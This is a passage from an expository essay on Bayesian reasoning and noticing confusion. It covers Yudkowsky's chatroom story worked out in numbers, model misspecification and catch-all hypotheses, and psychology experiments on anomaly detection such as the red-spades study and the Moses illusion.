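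Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher, described the same pattern of thought decades before Horwich. In his account of how people arrive at new hypotheses, someone observes a surprising fact and notices that if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be "a matter of course". She then has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. "Suspect" is the right word because other hypotheses may explain the fact equally well. A two-headed coin would make a run of heads a matter of course, but so would a conjuror who can make a coin land heads, and how much to believe each explanation still depends on the priors.

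Philosophers disagree about whether a long run of heads should surprise someone who knows the coin is fair. Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with 92 heads in a row. In *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*, Martin Smith argues that no single head is surprising, and that several independent, unsurprising events can't add up to a surprising one. Baras and Na'aman reply that they can. Elizabeth Bennet's attendance at a certain ball is insignificant, and so is Mr Darcy's, but it matters a great deal that both attend.

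On Baras and Na'aman's theory, a fact merits surprise when it is unexpected and significant to the person. It can be significant for personal, moral or aesthetic reasons, as well as for what she should believe. If her friends win a huge lottery prize, she should be surprised, although she has no reason to think that anyone rigged the draw. Surprise of this kind is no reason to suspect her model. A fact can also need explaining without being surprising. Baras points out that after a thousand heads in a row nobody would be surprised by another, but the run would need an explanation as much as ever.

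The dispute about the 92 heads matters little outside the theatre, because nobody can be that sure a coin is fair. A fair coin has about a 1 in 5 × 10²⁷ chance of landing heads 92 times in a row. Even someone who first put the chance of a two-headed coin at one in a trillion should end up practically certain that the coin has two heads.

### The chatroom story in numbers

Yudkowsky gives no probabilities, so the figures in this table are illustrative. The priors apply after he had heard about the chest pains and the ambulance but before he heard what the paramedics did. The second column gives the probability, under each hypothesis, of hearing next that the paramedics said it was nothing and left.

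| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the report | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend made the story up | 5% | 0.3 | 0.01500 | 58% |
| The story is true, and paramedics often leave such patients | 2% | 0.3 | 0.00600 | 23% |
| The story is true, and paramedics almost never do this | 93% | 0.005 | 0.00465 | 18% |

An invented story is fairly likely to include the paramedics' departure, because something has to explain why the man is asking strangers for advice instead of lying in a hospital bed. Their departure would also be common if Yudkowsky was wrong about paramedics. In the last row, the story is true and his model is right, but something very unusual happened. This hypothesis is by far the most probable at the start and the least probable at the end.

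When he forced an explanation, he kept the honest exception but ignored its low likelihood. Once he had thought of a reason for the paramedics to leave, their leaving no longer seemed odd, and he in effect raised the 0.005 to 0.3. With 0.3 in all three rows, the posteriors are the same as the priors, so he would remain 93 percent sure that the story was true and that his model was right.

He could legitimately make the report likelier by adding a detail, such as that the pain was so obviously muscular that the paramedics were free to go. But he must then lower the prior to reflect how rarely that detail holds. If it holds in one such call in 60 and gives the report a probability of 0.3, the product is 0.93 × 1/60 × 0.3, which is again 0.00465. The commenters suggest that the friend might have refused to go, or that the ambulance might have been called away to a pile-up on the motorway. Anyone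 who had overlooked such possibilities should raise the 0.005 to allow for them. These exceptions would have to occur in more than 1.6 percent of such calls in total before an honest report of an exception became more probable than a lie.

The ranking of the other two hypotheses is less certain. One commenter insists that a stranger with no reason to lie is very unlikely to be lying, while another reports meeting liars on the internet far more often than people with chest pains. If the prior for a made-up story is set to 1 percent and the difference is assigned to the prior for the honest exception, a faulty model of paramedics becomes the most probable explanation at 43 percent, followed by the honest exception at 35 percent and the lie at 22 percent.

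The figure of 0.005 may also be too low. Men whom paramedics take to hospital rarely ask for help in chatrooms, so patients left behind will be overrepresented in the true stories told there. If the figure were 0.05, the honest exception would still be the most probable explanation, at 69 percent. Yudkowsky was right that he should have considered a lie, but the case for believing in one was weaker than it looks in hindsight.

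Yudkowsky also didn't need to decide whether the story was true before giving good advice. By the figures in the table, there was a roughly 40 percent chance that a real man had worsening chest pains. A commenter suggests saying, in effect, that the story is hard to believe but that the man should seek help if it is true. If the story was a lie, this advice would do almost no harm, because the liar wouldn't go to the emergency room. The forced explanation led Yudkowsky to reassure someone who, for all he knew, was having a heart attack.

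### Which assumption to blame

Yudkowsky's expectation depended on at least two assumptions, that the friend was honest and that paramedics always take such patients to hospital. The report was evidence against the two together, but it didn't show which was wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. Physicists need many assumptions, including some about their instruments, to derive a prediction from a theory, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false.

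Bayes's rule can divide the blame. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens isolated the effect of learning merely that a main hypothesis, h, and an auxiliary assumption, a, are not both true:

P(h | not both) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(h and a))

In the chatroom example, let h be the claim that the friend is honest and a the claim that Yudkowsky is right about paramedics. The prior for h is 95 percent, and the prior that both claims are true is 93 percent. Assuming that a is true if the story is a lie, the prior for a is 98 percent. If the report had completely ruled out both claims being true, confidence in h would have fallen to 29 percent and confidence in a to 71 percent, so the claim that was less certain at the start would have lost more.

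The division can be even more uneven when one assumption's failure would explain the observation much better than another's. In 1979, Jon Dorling, another philosopher of science, worked through an example from nineteenth-century astronomy. A scientist is 90 percent sure of Newton's theory and 60 percent sure that tidal friction doesn't noticeably affect calculations of the Moon's motion. Together, these two assumptions predict the wrong motion. On Dorling's figures, confidence in Newton's theory hardly changes, but confidence in the assumption about tides falls below 1 percent. This is because tidal friction would make the observed motion fairly likely, and the scientist has no rival to Newton's theory that would do the same.

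Scientists have good reason not to abandon a successful theory the first time an observation doesn't fit it. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, used the word "anomaly" for an observation that goes against what an accepted theory leads scientists to expect. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he gives the example of Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays after noticing that a screen in his laboratory glowed when it should have stayed dark. But Kuhn also argued that scientists put up with most anomalies, and that someone who stopped to examine every one would get little work done.

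Even experts can't always tell from an anomaly which of their assumptions is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later blamed another unseen planet for an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. There was no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with general relativity.

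Wishes can easily bias what people blame for a surprise. Suppose an interviewer has told the job applicant that she has the job, and on Monday the firm emails her a rejection. Before the email, she thought there was a 4 percent chance that the firm would change its mind and a 1 percent chance that it would send her a rejection by mistake. Either would fully explain the email, so the probabilities should now be 80 and 20 percent. With a wish factor of 4 in favour of a mistake, she puts each at 50 percent. She has noticed that something is wrong and has not denied any evidence, but she has shifted some of the blame from the interviewer's promise to a clerk.

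Rereading the email won't correct her, because both explanations predict every word of it. She needs to check something the explanations predict differently, such as what the firm says when she calls.

A wish can also affect the applicant's judgment earlier, when she decides whether to pay attention to her confusion. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes that people naturally ignore an odd fact if it conflicts with a belief they are attached to. The applicant might investigate every small oddity in a rejection but none in an offer. As with selective stopping, she could judge everything she investigated fairly and still find mostly the errors that had counted against her hopes.

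### Tricks, true stories and remembered hunches

People also need to notice confusion when a deception is more skilful than a clumsy lie. Suppose a man asks his friend to pick a card from an ordinary-looking pack, then names it. A guess would have a 1 in 52 chance of being right. If she initially gave a 10 percent chance to his knowing a trick that never fails, and otherwise expected him to guess, she should now be 85 percent sure he used a trick. Mind-reading would also explain his success, but no better than a trick does, so if it was a hundred million times less probable than a trick before he named the card, it still is.

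She may remain confused about how he did it. Conjurors get their audiences to make false assumptions without noticing, for example that all the cards in the pack are different. Her confusion is a sign that one of her assumptions is false, but the alternatives she considers may not include the right one. A stage audience expects to see something apparently impossible, so seeing it is no reason for them to revise their beliefs about physics.

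The friend in the chatroom was careless, or perhaps just ignorant about ambulances. But one commenter warns that even a moderately clever deceiver can avoid causing confusion by telling a story that fits what the listener already believes, turning this "strength" against her. Such a fit is therefore only weak evidence that a story is true, especially when the speaker knows what the listener expects.

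The same is true of honest explanations. Another commenter recalls a grandmother who managed a credit union, which a state auditor inspected every month for over twenty years. She said the auditor didn't believe a woman could run one, and her relatives, who knew what those decades were like, found nothing odd in that. Her husband, the accountant, said that on the first visit he had pointed out a beginner's mistake in the auditor's arithmetic, and the auditor had stormed out. Both explanations may be true, but the relatives had felt no need for a second one.

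Sometimes a strange report is true and the model is wrong. In a reply under his essay, Yudkowsky describes a friend who was walking at night when a blur with bright floating objects appeared across her vision, followed by a terrible headache. She drew half-circles with their left sides missing. Yudkowsky had studied neurology and feared a stroke, which needs treatment within hours. But the medical advice line told her to see a doctor in the next day or two, and the nurse at the emergency room seemed unworried. She was having a migraine. Yudkowsky had read about strokes because they matter to brain research, but he didn't know the symptoms of migraines, which are much more common, so the staff's calm didn't fit his model.

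The feeling was the same kind as in the chatroom, so it alone can't show whether to reject the report or the model. Someone who always rejects the report will dismiss true accounts of things outside her own experience. One critic of the essay gives racism and sexism as examples, comparing people who doubt such accounts to programmers who ignore a bug report because they can't reproduce the bug. Another commenter replies that asking for better evidence is not the same as refusing to believe. Bayes's rule supports the critic when the listener knows little about the subject. If the chance that Yudkowsky was wrong about paramedics had been 20 percent instead of 2, and the chance of a lie had stayed at 5 percent, the report would have made it 76 percent likely that he was wrong and 19 percent likely that the friend was lying.

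The first comment under the essay makes a more general objection, that people remember the times they ignored a hunch that proved right and forget the many hunches that came to nothing. Some people always expect the worst, and they gain more confidence when they are right than they lose when they are wrong. The chatroom story is an example of a memorable hunch, since Yudkowsky would have had no reason to write about it if the friend had been honest.

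The feeling is still useful despite this objection, but the objection affects how far to trust it. Suppose a woman hears 1,000 reports, of which 50 are false or conflict with a mistaken belief of hers. If she feels confused by 60 percent of those and by 10 percent of the others, she will be confused 125 times, 30 of them because of a real problem. When she is confused, the chance of a problem is therefore 24 percent rather than 5 percent, which is high enough to justify asking a question or two. But if she remembers all 30 successes and only a fifth of the 95 false alarms, she will think her confusion points to a real problem 61 percent of the time.

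She would then accuse too many honest people of lying. To find out how reliable her confusion is, she would have to write down each instance before she learns how it turned out, and keep the false alarms in the count. She would also need to check some of the reports that didn't confuse her, to find out how many problems she had missed.

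## When every explanation considered is wrong

In the chatroom calculation, the right explanation was on the list, and Yudkowsky only had to weigh it against the others. Bayes's rule also gives an answer when every hypothesis on the list is false, and that answer can assign one of them just as high a probability.

Suppose a gambler is sure that a coin lands heads either 50 or 60 percent of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. She then sees 90 heads in 100 tosses. The table also includes two hypotheses she has not considered.

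| How often the coin lands heads | Considered? | Probability of exactly 90 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | yes | 1 in 73 quadrillion |
| 60% | yes | 2 in 100 billion |
| 90% | no | 13% |
| A fixed percentage, with all values from 0 to 100 equally likely | no | 1% |

The result is about 1.4 million times as probable at 60 percent as at 50, so Bayes's rule makes her almost certain of 60 percent. But none of the hypotheses she is considering is true, a situation called misspecification.

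Her final degree of belief doesn't show that anything is wrong. If the coin really did land heads 60 percent of the time, about 700 tosses would typically leave her just as sure. The two cases differ in how improbable the result was under the hypothesis she came to favor, and she loses that information when she scales up her beliefs so that they sum to 1. Confusion could still alert her to the problem, if 90 heads seemed odd to her even after she had settled on one hypothesis.

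### Where beliefs settle

The statistician Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to such a person's beliefs as evidence accumulates. Under certain conditions, her belief ends up within a particular set of hypotheses. If one of her hypotheses is true, the set contains only that one. If none is, the set may contain several, and her belief may never stop shifting among them.

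The set consists of the hypotheses with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a measure of how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. If a coin really lands heads with probability q, the divergence of a hypothesis that puts this probability at p is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If the gambler's coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, D is 0.23 for her 60 percent hypothesis and 0.37 for the other. On average, each toss adds the difference, about 0.14, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 60 percent. Over 100 tosses, this multiplies the odds by 1.4 million. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a similar result for models too flexible to describe with a finite list of numbers.

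The closest hypothesis in this sense can be far from the truth in the ordinary sense. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 percent of the time, and a man who is sure that it is either fair or two-headed sees 99 heads and one tail. The tail rules out a two-headed coin, so he becomes certain that the coin is fair, even though it behaves much more like a two-headed one. If something happens that had zero probability under a hypothesis, the probability of that hypothesis falls to zero, and no other evidence can raise it.

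Beliefs can also swing back and forth forever. Suppose a coin is fair, but a woman considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 percent of the time or 60 percent, and at first thinks them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60 percent hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. She will be 98 percent sure of the 60 percent hypothesis whenever heads are ten ahead, and just as sure of the 40 percent hypothesis whenever tails are ten ahead. More tosses make such false confidence more likely, and after 10,000 there is a 93 percent chance that she will be at least 98 percent sure of one of the two wrong hypotheses.

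If she had ignored the tosses and stayed undecided, she would have correctly expected heads half the time. Using Berk's framework, Bervoets, Faure and Renou likewise argue that departing from Bayes's rule may benefit someone learning alone.

The harm from misspecification also depends on what the person needs to decide. The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, say it can range from non-existent to profound. The gambler will correctly prefer heads to tails, but she will refuse to pay 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, although it is worth 90 cents on average. Gelman and Shalizi also note that a strict Bayesian whose hypotheses exclude the truth is still certain that she will converge on it, just as Dawid's coherent forecaster had to be certain of turning out well calibrated.

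### Leaving room for "something else"

One repair is to reserve some probability for hypotheses that nobody has thought of, which philosophers and statisticians group together as the catch-all hypothesis. In a 1962 discussion reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". The British statistician George Barnard said that we don't know how probable it is that a penny lands heads, given "something else". When a third statistician, Dennis Lindley, wrote the reserved probability as ε, the traditional symbol for a tiny number, Barnard objected that "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that the probability might be anything up to 1.

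The gambler can still use the catch-all to detect that both her hypotheses may be wrong. Suppose she reserves 1 percent for "something else". She can't say how probable 90 heads would be in that case, but if the probability is above about one in a billion, "something else" is now more probable than her two hypotheses together. If it is 1 percent, as in the last row of the table, a reserve of only one in a million would make "something else" about 1,000 times as probable as the two together. Savage thought the catch-all usually had a very small probability. That may be true beforehand, but a surprising enough result can make it the most probable hypothesis on the list. For this reason, Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding "none of the above" does more than slightly correct the other probabilities.

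But once the gambler favours "something else" over every explanation she had considered, she no longer has a prediction for the next toss. The coin might be biased towards heads, or a conjuror might be about to switch to tails.

The missing likelihood also allows wishful thinking. Suppose the job applicant gets her rejection email and decides that something else must be going on at the firm. Since nobody can say how probable the email would be in that case, she can choose whatever figure keeps her hopes up. The catch-all's vagueness leaves room for explanations she hasn't considered, but it also lets her avoid almost any unwelcome conclusion.

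Philosophers have tried to make the catch-all more precise. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, trace the idea to Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that it should have no numerical probability. John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, so each takes its initial probability from the reserve and leaves the probabilities of older theories unchanged. Earman worried that later theories would start with lower and lower probabilities. If the reserve is 10 percent and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth will start at about 0.01 percent. Evidence as strong as the 90 heads would easily overcome such a low prior, but ordinary evidence might not.

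### Checking a model against its own predictions

Another repair doesn't require an alternative hypothesis. George Box, a British statistician, argued in 1980 that Bayesians should check whether their data look like something their model would produce. Gelman and Shalizi recommend a version called a posterior predictive check:

1. Fit the model to the data in the usual way.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many new sets of data of the same size.
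3. Choose a feature of the data, and see how often the simulations are as extreme in that respect as the real data.

The gambler's fitted model is a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Nearly all of her simulated series will have between 45 and 75 heads, and only about 2 in 100 billion will have 90 or more. She can conclude that something is wrong without knowing what. The check also keeps her from treating every improbable result as suspicious. Even 60 heads, the most probable number under her model, has only an 8 percent chance, but it lies in the middle of the simulated results.

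A check can detect only the faults that show up in the chosen feature. Suppose the gambler sees 60 heads in a row, followed by 40 tails. The number of heads is exactly what she would expect at 60 percent, so checking that number reveals nothing wrong. Checking the longest run would expose the problem, but she has to think of it first. A vague sense that the series looks strange may prompt her to.

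Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer to check a model with graphs rather than a single number, partly because a graph can show how the model fails. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects American state legislatures. Their first model, a standard one, assumed that redistricting shifts the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. When they plotted the data, the model clearly did not fit. They replaced it with one in which the effect depends on the existing advantage, and found that redistricting mainly reduced the bias towards whichever party had it. They adopted this second model after seeing the first one fail, not by giving it a probability at the start and waiting for that probability to rise.

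Some philosophers would object that an improbable result should not count against a model unless another hypothesis explains it better. Gelman and Shalizi reply with the example of physics around 1900, when a series of anomalies had made it clear that Newtonian physics could not be the whole truth, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. The example supports searching for a new theory more clearly than abandoning the old one, because engineers still needed to calculate how bridges would behave and Newton's laws were their best tool.

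A failed check also does not always matter. Gelman and Shalizi think every model in the social sciences is false, so a researcher with enough data could reject any of them. They therefore ask whether a particular failure would undermine the conclusions the researcher wants to draw. If the gambler's model put heads at 60 percent and the true figure were 60.1, millions of tosses would reveal the error, but it would hardly ever affect her bets.

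### Switching to another prior

In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, the economist Ortoleva (2012) proposes a rule for deciding when to abandon a prior and what to replace it with. A person starts with several possible priors, ranked by how probable she thinks each one is, but uses only the most probable. When news arrives, she checks how probable it was under that prior. If that probability is above a fixed threshold, she updates the prior by Bayes's rule. Otherwise, she uses the news to update the probabilities of all the priors, switches to the one that is now most probable, and updates that prior on the news.

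Suppose the gambler is 99 percent confident in her first prior, that the coin is ordinary and lands heads 50 or 60 percent of the time. She gives the remaining 1 percent to a second prior, that it is a trick coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. She goes back to her list of priors if the one she is using gave the result a probability below one in a thousand. The first prior gave 90 heads a probability of about one in 100 billion, so she goes back. The trick coin is now more than 100 million times as probable as the ordinary one, and she expects heads 90 percent of the time.

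The rule works here because she already had the right hypothesis on her list. But if she had averaged over both priors from the start, Bayes's rule would have led her to the same conclusion without a threshold. Ortoleva suggests people might use only one prior because considering every model takes effort. The rule therefore helps someone who has been neglecting a hypothesis, but not someone who has never thought of it.

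Its results can also depend on whether the evidence is judged piece by piece or all at once. The gambler would never reconsider if she applied the threshold to each toss separately, because her first prior never makes a head or a tail less than 40 percent likely. If she applied it to the exact sequence of 100 tosses, she would have to reconsider whatever the sequence was. Reconsidering after an ordinary sequence would do no harm, since she would still favor the ordinary coin.

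Ortoleva's rule partly describes how people overreact to dramatic news, for example when investors change their whole view of the economy after a financial crisis. Such a switch breaks Bayes's rule, so an opponent can find a set of bets on which the person is sure to lose. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that these sure losses are small if the person follows Bayes's rule except for rare switches to a new model. This result does not protect a person who changes models whenever she dislikes the answer.

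### Adding a hypothesis after seeing the evidence

Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example of someone who starts without a suitable hypothesis. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected if the kitchen follows the rules and 20 percent if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. This result is about three million times as probable if the kitchen breaks the rules, so with equal priors she should be almost certain that it does. But even if it does, the probability of five positives was only 0.03 percent. This prompts her to think of a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

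Under Wenmackers and Romeijn's approach, the inspector can give the new hypothesis a prior as if she had considered it from the start, then apply the old evidence to it. If its prior equals the others, it is now 3,125 times as probable as the hypothesis that the kitchen breaks the rules. She goes from near certainty about the kitchen to knowing hardly more about it than before she ordered, because contaminated strips would have been positive whether or not the kitchen followed the rules.

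Until the inspector thinks of the strips, her probabilities are conditional on one of her hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation as a consequence of keeping an open mind. Their model doesn't cover the decision to look for a new hypothesis, although they note that a surprising result will typically prompt it. The inspector's confusion helps her make that decision.

Setting a prior after seeing the evidence is also risky. If the gambler sees 65 heads and then thinks of a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time, this new hypothesis makes the result 1.7 times as probable as her 60 percent hypothesis does. But she chose 65 because of the result. If she instead spreads the new hypothesis's probability evenly over all percentages, the result is five times as probable under the 60 percent hypothesis. If she sees 90 heads and thinks of a 90 percent coin, the same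 correction reduces the new hypothesis's advantage thirteenfold, but the result is still hundreds of millions of times as probable under the new hypothesis as under the 60 percent one.

Ordinary Bayesians have a guarantee that their predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis if it is among those they consider. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method lacks this guarantee. For example, the gambler might keep inventing hypotheses that fit every toss so far. Each will fit the past tosses better than the true hypothesis does but fail on new ones, and she can go on replacing each failed hypothesis with another forever. The paper offers a modified method that restores a version of the guarantee.

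Wenmackers and Romeijn also require a new hypothesis to leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged, a principle that economists call reverse Bayesianism. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require this. Suppose the inspector already suspected the kitchen because a colleague's tests there last month, with strips from a different box, were positive. Once she realises that strips can be contaminated, she should trust those tests less too. So even assuming today's strips are fine, she should now think it less likely that the kitchen breaks the rules, relative to the possibility that it follows them. In an experiment, Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found that people did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when an unforeseen event put them in a new situation that kept elements of the old one.

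### How a wrong model can hide the evidence against it

All these repairs assume that the person notices the surprising result. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, the economists Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) explain why the person may not. People pay attention to what seems relevant, and they use their current model to judge relevance.

In one of their examples, a patient takes a useless cold medicine. Her colds clear up quickly 70 percent of the time with or without it, but she is sure that only 40 percent do without it. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she tracks the colds she treats, finds that 70 percent clear up quickly, and credits the medicine with the extra 30 percentage points. She could discover her mistake by tracking the colds she leaves untreated, but she ignores them because she thinks she already knows how often they clear up quickly.

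She would have been better off if she had also been unsure about untreated colds, because she would then have tracked both kinds and found no difference. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that this is why newcomers and outside consultants can catch mistakes. They also mention a bagel seller who persistently set the wrong prices. The economist Steven Levitt found the mistake using records the seller already had.

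The theory also predicts that people will get stuck with distinctions that are too coarse more often than with ones that are too fine. People who track an unimportant difference will eventually find that it doesn't matter, but if they ignore an important one, they won't collect the data that would reveal it.

The gambler can miss her 90 heads in the same way. If tickets on heads cost 75 cents, she will refuse them under both of her hypotheses, so she has no reason to count. If they cost 55 cents, her choice depends on which hypothesis is right, so she has a reason to count, and the full count would surprise her. But if an assistant counts for her and reports only which hypothesis is ahead, the assistant will correctly report "60 percent", and she will buy her tickets without ever hearing about the 90 heads. The posterior in Bayes's rule likewise shows only how the hypotheses compare with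 each other, not how badly they all fit the data.

A person in this position may keep a harmful false belief for years without wanting it to be true, so persistence alone is weak evidence of wishful updating. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that people don't realistically ignore everything outside their model, since anyone would notice a mushroom cloud on the horizon. Their definition of noticing an error also depends on a compelling alternative that makes what the person has seen far more probable. They usually take this alternative to be the truth and do not try to explain how the person would think of it.

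### Whether the missing step belongs to probability theory

Some critics in and around the rationalist community take such cases to show that the most important part of reasoning lies outside Bayes's rule. In *Against strong bayesianism*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo disputes the idea that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality that should guide our view of less capable reasoners, including people. He does not object to Bayesian statistics. His later essay *Why I’m not a Bayesian* draws its two main objections from the philosophy of science.

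*Against bayesianism* argues that Bayesian concepts help people mainly because they have suggestive names, which hide how much people rely on intuition when they apply the theory to real life. A reader connects this argument to an older critique by the writer David Chapman. Commenters on that critique concluded that LessWrong is valuable to many people for its simple, practical insights, which can be understood without the Bayesian framework.

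This is largely true of noticing confusion. The gambler can see that 90 heads is odd without a formula, and a formula won't give her the idea of a trick coin. But she needs probability theory to see why her two hypotheses leave her so confident, and to avoid giving too much credit to a hypothesis she made up to fit the result. With 65 heads, intuition alone might easily have led her to prefer the invented hypothesis.

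Defenders of Bayesianism can reply that she should have started with a prior that covered more than two values. If she had considered every chance of heads from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, then after 90 heads in 100 tosses she would have put the chance of another head at 89 percent, without needing to become confused or invent a new hypothesis. This is a good answer to the original example.

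Her broad prior works because it now includes the truth. Suppose the coin instead alternates perfectly between heads and tails. Her prior still assumes that each toss is independent of the last, so she will conclude that heads has about a 50 percent chance and keep predicting that forever, like the forecaster who gave a 50 percent chance of rain when it rained every other day. She could add hypotheses about alternation, then longer patterns, then trickery. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer program could generate, but no computer can calculate it exactly. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that a prior covering every model compatible with what we know would be useful, because nobody could work with it or interpret the results.

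Another reply keeps probabilities but loosens the rule for changing them. LessWrong's entry on radical probabilism credits this view to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and describes it as rejecting the strong connection between Bayes's rule and updating. Demski, who defends it in *Radical Probabilism*, notes that Jeffrey was uncomfortable with becoming 100 percent certain of anything, even an observation. On this view, the gambler's beliefs at any one time should still obey the laws of probability, but she may change them in ways Bayes's rule does not dictate. If she thinks of a trick coin on Saturday, she can move from 60 percent to 90 and be rational on both days.

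That describes a sensible change of mind better than strict Bayesianism does. But even if the gambler is allowed to change her mind this way, she still doesn't know when to start looking for a new hypothesis, or why she should think of a trick coin and not a dishonest assistant. So the critics are right that neither reply supplies the missing idea. Probability theory still has a part in finding it, because the gambler can calculate from her own hypothesis that she should almost never see 90 heads.

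The looser rule also removes a safeguard against wishful thinking. Someone who must follow Bayes's rule can't raise her confidence in a belief without claiming that some evidence supports it, and other people can challenge that claim. If she may also revise her beliefs after rethinking the problem, she can choose to rethink it only when the evidence is going against what she wants to believe.

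## How well people notice what does not fit, and whether they can learn to

The gambler can start looking for a new hypothesis only if 90 heads strikes her as odd. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people notice anomalies, often by planting an error and seeing who misses it.

### Red spades and black hearts

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students five playing cards each, one at a time. Some were trick cards in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds at first and then for longer and longer, up to a full second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row. On average, the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise trick cards. They recognised every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about one trick card in ten even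 when shown it for a full second.

All but one of the students at some point mistook a trick card for a normal one, for example by calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Some saw a compromise, such as a purple six. Sixteen became so confused that they lost track of what they were looking at, and one said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

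Some students reported that something was wrong with a card before they could say what it was. Bruner and Postman call this a "sense of wrongness", and it is much like the feeling Yudkowsky ignored in the chatroom. It often led students to give up a mistaken idea, but it could also draw their attention to a side issue. Six students who mistook black hearts for spades, or red spades for hearts, complained that the symbols were pointing the wrong way. They were right about that, but two of the six never worked out why.

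Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing what they do not expect. Bayes's rule suggests that many of the mistakes may have been reasonable. Suppose a student thinks that one card in 10,000 has the wrong colour, and what she glimpses is 100 times as likely if the card is a red spade as if it is a heart. The card is still about 99 percent likely to be a heart. Seeing a trick card should make her expect more of them, and the students did get faster at recognising them. They needed 360 milliseconds when a trick card was the first card they saw, 230 after one earlier trick card, and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards alone did not help.

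FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one later version of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". Reasonable expectations may therefore explain the slow recognition of trick cards better than resistance does, although it is hard to justify 44 identical mistakes this way.

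### Moses on the Ark

Naming a card in a tenth of a second is very different from judging a stranger's story. The Moses illusion is a little closer, because it involves language and general knowledge. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this in 1981. According to The Conversation, 80 percent of their participants missed the error, even though the researchers had warned them that some questions would contain errors. The illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. People are more likely to miss a wrong name when it resembles the right one, just as they are more likely to miss a lie that fits what they already believe.

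One commenter suspected that politeness had kept Yudkowsky from questioning the chatroom story. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether politeness or lack of effort explains the Moses illusion, using four experiments with 914 participants. Every question was multiple-choice, and one option was that the question could not be answered, so participants could point out an error without being rude. In one experiment, 200 Americans still answered 54 percent of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, and 52 percent of those where they later showed that they knew the right name.

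In another experiment, some students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They fell for about 8 of the 20 faulty questions, while students with no money at stake fell for 9.6. Trying harder seems to help only a little. Knowledge of the subject may help too. Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave faulty questions about biology and history to graduate students in those fields, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite the study as evidence that expertise weakens the illusion.

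The 200 Americans called about a third of the faulty questions unanswerable, but only about 2 percent of the sound ones. Half the questions were faulty, so 93 percent of their objections were correct. If only one question in 100 had been faulty and they had objected at the same rates, about 12 percent of their objections would have been correct. They would probably also have caught a smaller share of the errors, since *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people are better at catching errors when errors are more common.

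People who miss the error in a question may still feel some doubt. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 Americans to answer each question twice. The first time, participants had five seconds and had to keep a pattern of crosses in mind, which left them little chance to reflect. The second time, they could think for as long as they liked. They spotted 20 percent of the errors the first time and 36 percent the second. Their confidence in their first answers averaged 72 percent when they answered a faulty question wrongly, compared with 90 percent when they answered a sound question correctly.

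Part of this gap arises because the 90 percent figure leaves out sound questions that participants got wrong, and they were presumably unsure about many of those. Including them would lower the figure to about 85 percent, still well above 72 percent.

Participants' doubt was strongest when they went on to correct their answer. When they gave a wrong answer both times, as they did for 63 percent of the faulty questions, they were only slightly less confident in their first answer than in a correct answer to a sound question. That difference was no longer statistically significant once Beucler and colleagues excluded "Don't know" responses. The rationalist advice to heed a faint sense of wrongness could therefore help people who already half notice a problem, but in the most common kind of failure, people may hardly feel that anything is wrong.

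### Explaining an anomaly away

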